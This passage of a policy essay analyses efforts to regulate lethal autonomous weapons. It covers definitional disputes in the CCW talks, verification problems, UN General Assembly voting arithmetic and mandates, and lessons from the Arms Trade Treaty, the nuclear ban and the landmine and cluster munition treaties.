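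A cumulative definition excludes weapons in a different way, by covering only systems that "identify, select and engage" targets autonomously, performing all three tasks. Suppose a soldier studies aerial footage, identifies forty lorries as military, and gives a drone the list. The drone then chooses which ones to attack, and when. On a strict reading, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because it selected and engaged its targets but did not identify them. Yet no person decided to attack any particular lorry, or looked again before the drone struck. The Red Cross's usual definition would cover the drone, because it requires only that a weapon select targets and apply force to them.

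States largely dealt with the first problem. On 31 August 2026 China proposed limiting the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair replied that armies often find new uses for weapons, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. According to the 4 September transcript, he then put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can burn through an engine can presumably also kill the driver, so the definition would cover it.

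However, the agreed text still joins the three tasks with "and". It also excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine a "specific group of targets" for it. The Chair gave the example of a particular formation that those people had identified. Norway thought that targets in different parts of the battlefield would not qualify as a group. That reading would bring the forty lorries back under the rules, but another state might read the phrase more broadly.

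Varella asked in 2025 whether states were comfortable with some autonomous weapons, "maybe even most of them", being used "without any regulation whatsoever". That goes too far, because humanitarian law still governs weapons outside the definition, as France pointed out in August 2026. The soldier who sends the drone must still take precautions against hitting farmers, but would not be bound by any new rules on human control.

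### Non-binding rules and verification

Some officials would settle for less than a treaty. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute explains their reasoning that declarations or guidance on existing law may influence behaviour and help prepare for binding rules later. He thinks presenting the options as a ban or nothing obscures points on which states already agree.

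A declaration that the United States accepted might well restrain it more than a treaty it ignored. But the argument for going step by step depends on states taking the later steps, and in September Turkey asked the expert group to record its view that the work should not lead to a binding instrument. Voluntary limits are also easy to drop, as Google showed when it dropped its pledge.

Verification would be difficult under either kind of rule. Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and an inspector could not see that difference from the outside. Under the December 2025 rolling text, states would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. Turkey said that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data, which an outside inspector would probably need. Even with the code, an inspector could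 not tell whether a person had meaningful control over a particular attack without knowing what the operator saw and how long they had to decide.

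## Would negotiations in the UN General Assembly get round the blockage?

The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations even if Russia and the United States vote against them. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large margins in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but none launched negotiations. A treaty made there would also not bind states that chose not to join.

### Varella's case for the Assembly

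In September 2024 Varella argued that the Assembly would let states deal with all the risks of autonomous weapons and would stop a small group from blocking the outcome. In May 2025 Varella added that states outside the CCW could take part and campaigners could participate actively.

Roughly a third of the UN's 193 members have not joined the CCW, including Iran and North Korea, which both build attack drones. Negotiating in the General Assembly would include these states, making the talks more representative but not necessarily easier. When the Assembly voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, North Korea opposed it and Iran abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

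The Assembly could also take up subjects that some delegations want to keep out of the CCW. In August 2024 Israel defended the word "lethal", arguing that covering non-lethal force might lead the expert group into law enforcement, which Israel considered outside the CCW's mandate. Amnesty International told the same session that weapons often pass from armies to police and border forces. Amnesty thought delegations should find another forum if they could not consider this in the CCW. The Assembly can discuss policing, human rights and the spread of weapons to armed groups without a dispute over its mandate.

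A wide agenda has a drawback that Varella doesn't discuss. A government might accept limits on its army's weapons but refuse them for its border guards, so a treaty covering both could lose that government's support.

### How her demand changed

In November 2023 Varella and Acheson wanted states to move to "a more democratic forum", and named the Assembly as one place where the work would have to continue. By September 2024 Varella was asking for a resolution "mandating negotiations" in the Assembly that year. States set up two days of consultations instead. In May 2025 she presented these as a chance to build political will for negotiations. In March 2026 she called on delegations to launch negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference, and did not mention the Assembly as an alternative.

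This was a sensible retreat from her 2024 demand. The Assembly had passed up two chances to mandate negotiations, while support for negotiating on the Geneva text had grown quickly. The Review Conference could also mandate negotiations that November. But Varella hardly had a two-track strategy, because she never explained why a forum she had dismissed deserved another try, or what states should do if it failed.

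In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots advised states to declare their support for negotiations in the First Committee in the autumn, then seek a mandate at the Review Conference. If a state blocked the mandate, the others could use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference. The campaign thought one year of negotiations would be enough, and wanted willing states to go ahead even if others refused.

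The campaign's fallback, an Article 8 conference, was also a CCW procedure, and opponents could still argue that it had to work by consensus. The General Assembly's advantage is that states can settle the voting rules before negotiations begin.

### From a resolution to a treaty

The Assembly cannot impose a treaty on anyone. What it can do is convene a conference to write one, in roughly these steps:

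1. A group of governments tables a draft resolution in the First Committee, usually in October. The draft has to convene a conference, say what it should produce, and set dates.
2. The committee votes on the draft, and the full Assembly votes again about a month later.
3. The conference negotiates under its own rules of procedure, which the resolution may lay down in advance. If the rules allow voting, the conference can adopt a treaty over objections.
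4. Governments sign the treaty and then ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. It enters into force once enough of them have ratified, and binds only those that have.

The third step matters most for Varella's argument because a resolution's sponsors can bring back the veto by promising that the conference will work by consensus.

Each UN member has one vote, and the First Committee decides by a simple majority. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the full Assembly decides most questions the same way, but needs a two-thirds majority for important ones, including recommendations on international peace and security. Only yes and no votes count towards either majority.

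On 2 December 2024, 166 states voted for the resolution, 3 voted against, 15 abstained and 9 did not vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Only the 169 votes for and against counted, so a simple majority was 85 and two-thirds was 113. The resolution passed easily by either standard. Even if the other 27 members had all voted no, 86 per cent would have been in favour.

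That resolution only arranged consultations, and a mandate to negotiate would meet more resistance. The Assembly's December 2016 vote to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons is a better guide to how such a mandate would fare. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, but the resolution passed by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. A two-thirds majority of the 148 votes for and against would have been 99.

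By September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. If that many voted to do so, they would have a two-thirds majority as long as no more than 38 voted against. A single objector could do very little to stop them. According to the UN General Assembly's record, Russia's delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that he would vote against the first resolution on autonomous weapons and, separately, against four of its paragraphs, but the committee still adopted the resolution.

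### What the Assembly has done with its majority

The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions. The figure of 152 votes for the first resolution appears in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024).

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Ask the Secretary-General to gather views and report |
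| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Hold informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Call on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument |

In the report that the Assembly had requested, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. By March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, had told Le Poidevin that states would realistically miss the deadline.

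At least 96 states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, and most of the states and campaign groups there strongly supported a binding treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). Several supported an outright ban on weapons that target people or that cannot operate under meaningful human control. Reaching Critical Will thought the meeting achieved its two aims, which were to widen the discussion beyond what the expert group covers and to let states outside that group learn and engage.

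That assessment comes from Varella's own programme, and about half of the UN's members did not attend the consultations. The states most interested in a treaty may have been the most likely to attend. But the consultations showed that states could discuss ethics, security and human rights together without fighting over whether observers could speak, although they had no mandate to draft anything.

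In 2025 the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without saying where, but did not order a second round. It also called on CCW parties to work on the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish for negotiations. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

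Varella's own reporting contains some of the best evidence against her argument. In November 2024 she recorded Stop Killer Robots' regret that a small number of states, most with an interest in developing the weapons, had worked to "drastically lower the ambition" of that year's resolution. None of those states had a veto, and the resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, so its sponsors could have kept a bolder text, lost dozens of votes and still won. Either they valued wide support more than a stronger resolution, or they doubted that enough of their supporters were ready to negotiate in New York, and the consensus rule doesn't explain either reason.

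Many governments prefer the CCW. Fourteen, including China and Britain, called it the most appropriate forum that November, and the European Union called it the most relevant. Even Austria and New Zealand, which welcomed the New York consultations, described them as complementary to the expert group. Brazil's group had also offered to negotiate in the CCW.

These governments probably have practical reasons. Their military and legal experts have spent years on the Geneva text, and moving the talks might drive away Russia and the United States. Majority voting would get round the blockage only if a majority wanted to use it that way, and so far the majority has used its votes on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly mostly to encourage the talks in Geneva.

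### The Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban

Varella's most encouraging precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. In 2009 the Assembly convened a conference to negotiate it, but required decisions by consensus to win American support. The conference failed in July 2012, when the United States and Russia, among others, asked for more time. At a second conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

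States can therefore vote to adopt a treaty that a few of them have blocked, but the vote comes too late to remove concessions that negotiators have already made to get every state to agree. The Arms Trade Treaty also faced different objectors. The United States voted for that treaty but has been one of the main opponents of negotiations on autonomous weapons.

The later history of the Arms Trade Treaty gives some support to both sides. China abstained in the 2013 vote but joined the treaty in 2020, so a major power that doesn't join at first may do so later. The United States signed but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Russia has not joined.

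Supporters of the nuclear ban never required consensus. Their conference opened in March 2017 and adopted the treaty that July, by 122 votes to 1. The negotiations were fast partly because the strongest opponents stayed away. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined the treaty.

A treaty on autonomous weapons need not fail in the same way, because it would require less of states. A nuclear-armed state cannot join the nuclear ban without giving up its arsenal, but under the two-tier approach states could keep many autonomous weapons, subject to rules on their use. Stop Killer Robots points out that Brazil's group includes states that have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. If those states joined, the treaty would restrain at least some of the countries likely to build or buy such weapons.

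### The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have also negotiated weapons treaties outside the UN's forums. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, which they completed in 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted the resulting treaty in 2008.

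Canada and Norway invited governments that already shared the aim, so opponents had much less opportunity to weaken the text. At the final landmine negotiations, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but the other states refused and the United States did not sign. A treaty text would be harder to protect at an Assembly conference, because every UN member could attend and propose amendments, and sponsors hoping for a large vote would be tempted to accept some of them.

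Russia, China, India and the United States have joined neither treaty, so the treaties can change how the most powerful armies fight only if they influence states that never accepted them.

Some evidence suggests that weapons treaties influence countries that haven't joined them. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and Presidents Obama and Biden both limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing fewer orders and the political climate. It isn't clear how much of this the treaties caused. American restraint on mines began before the 1997 treaty, and commanders have reason to dislike a weapon that can injure their own troops.

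The war in Ukraine is the main evidence on the other side, and it suggests that stigma restrains governments only until they badly need the weapon. Russia has used cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines extensively there, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Even members of the landmine treaty have left it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn, which Le Poidevin attributes to Russian threats.

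Stigma would probably work less well on autonomous weapons than on landmines. A mine in a field is plain evidence that an army used one, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or the drone's software chose the target, so a government accused of using a banned weapon could deny it.

A treaty might still affect non-members through trade. If members refused to buy weapons without adequate human control, manufacturers would have a reason to build that control into the models they sell everywhere, though they might instead make separate versions for members and non-members.

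### Is it worth having a treaty without the major powers?

Brazil replies to this objection that having every major power take part in the negotiations is useful but not "an absolute value". At the August 2024 session, its delegation wanted states to explore "all avenues" towards the best possible instrument, with as many members as possible, in force as soon as possible. These aims conflict, because waiting for Russia might eventually bring in more members but would delay the treaty and probably weaken it.

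Brazil's position makes most sense if a treaty is valuable because it binds the states that join. France and Pakistan both support negotiations, and clear rules on human control of weapons used by their forces would be worth having even if Russia ignored them. But neither has promised to join talks in the General Assembly, and France is among the states that prefer the CCW. If France stayed out as well as Russia and the United States, an Assembly treaty would be much less useful.

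In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that if the CCW could not agree, some countries might pursue "a breakaway treaty elsewhere". The November mandate has probably made that less likely for now. The Assembly could still open negotiations before 2028, but governments that have just agreed to work on an instrument in Geneva would find it awkward to start rival talks, and small delegations would struggle to staff both.

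The Arms Trade Treaty suggests a better time to go to the General Assembly. If the Geneva talks produce a full draft treaty and Russia blocks it in 2028, supporters could take the draft to the Assembly and ask for a vote, as the Arms Trade Treaty's supporters did in 2013. This would work only if the draft were worth adopting. If the talks produced only a weak political declaration or a text full of concessions to Russia, supporters would have to start negotiations again in New York.
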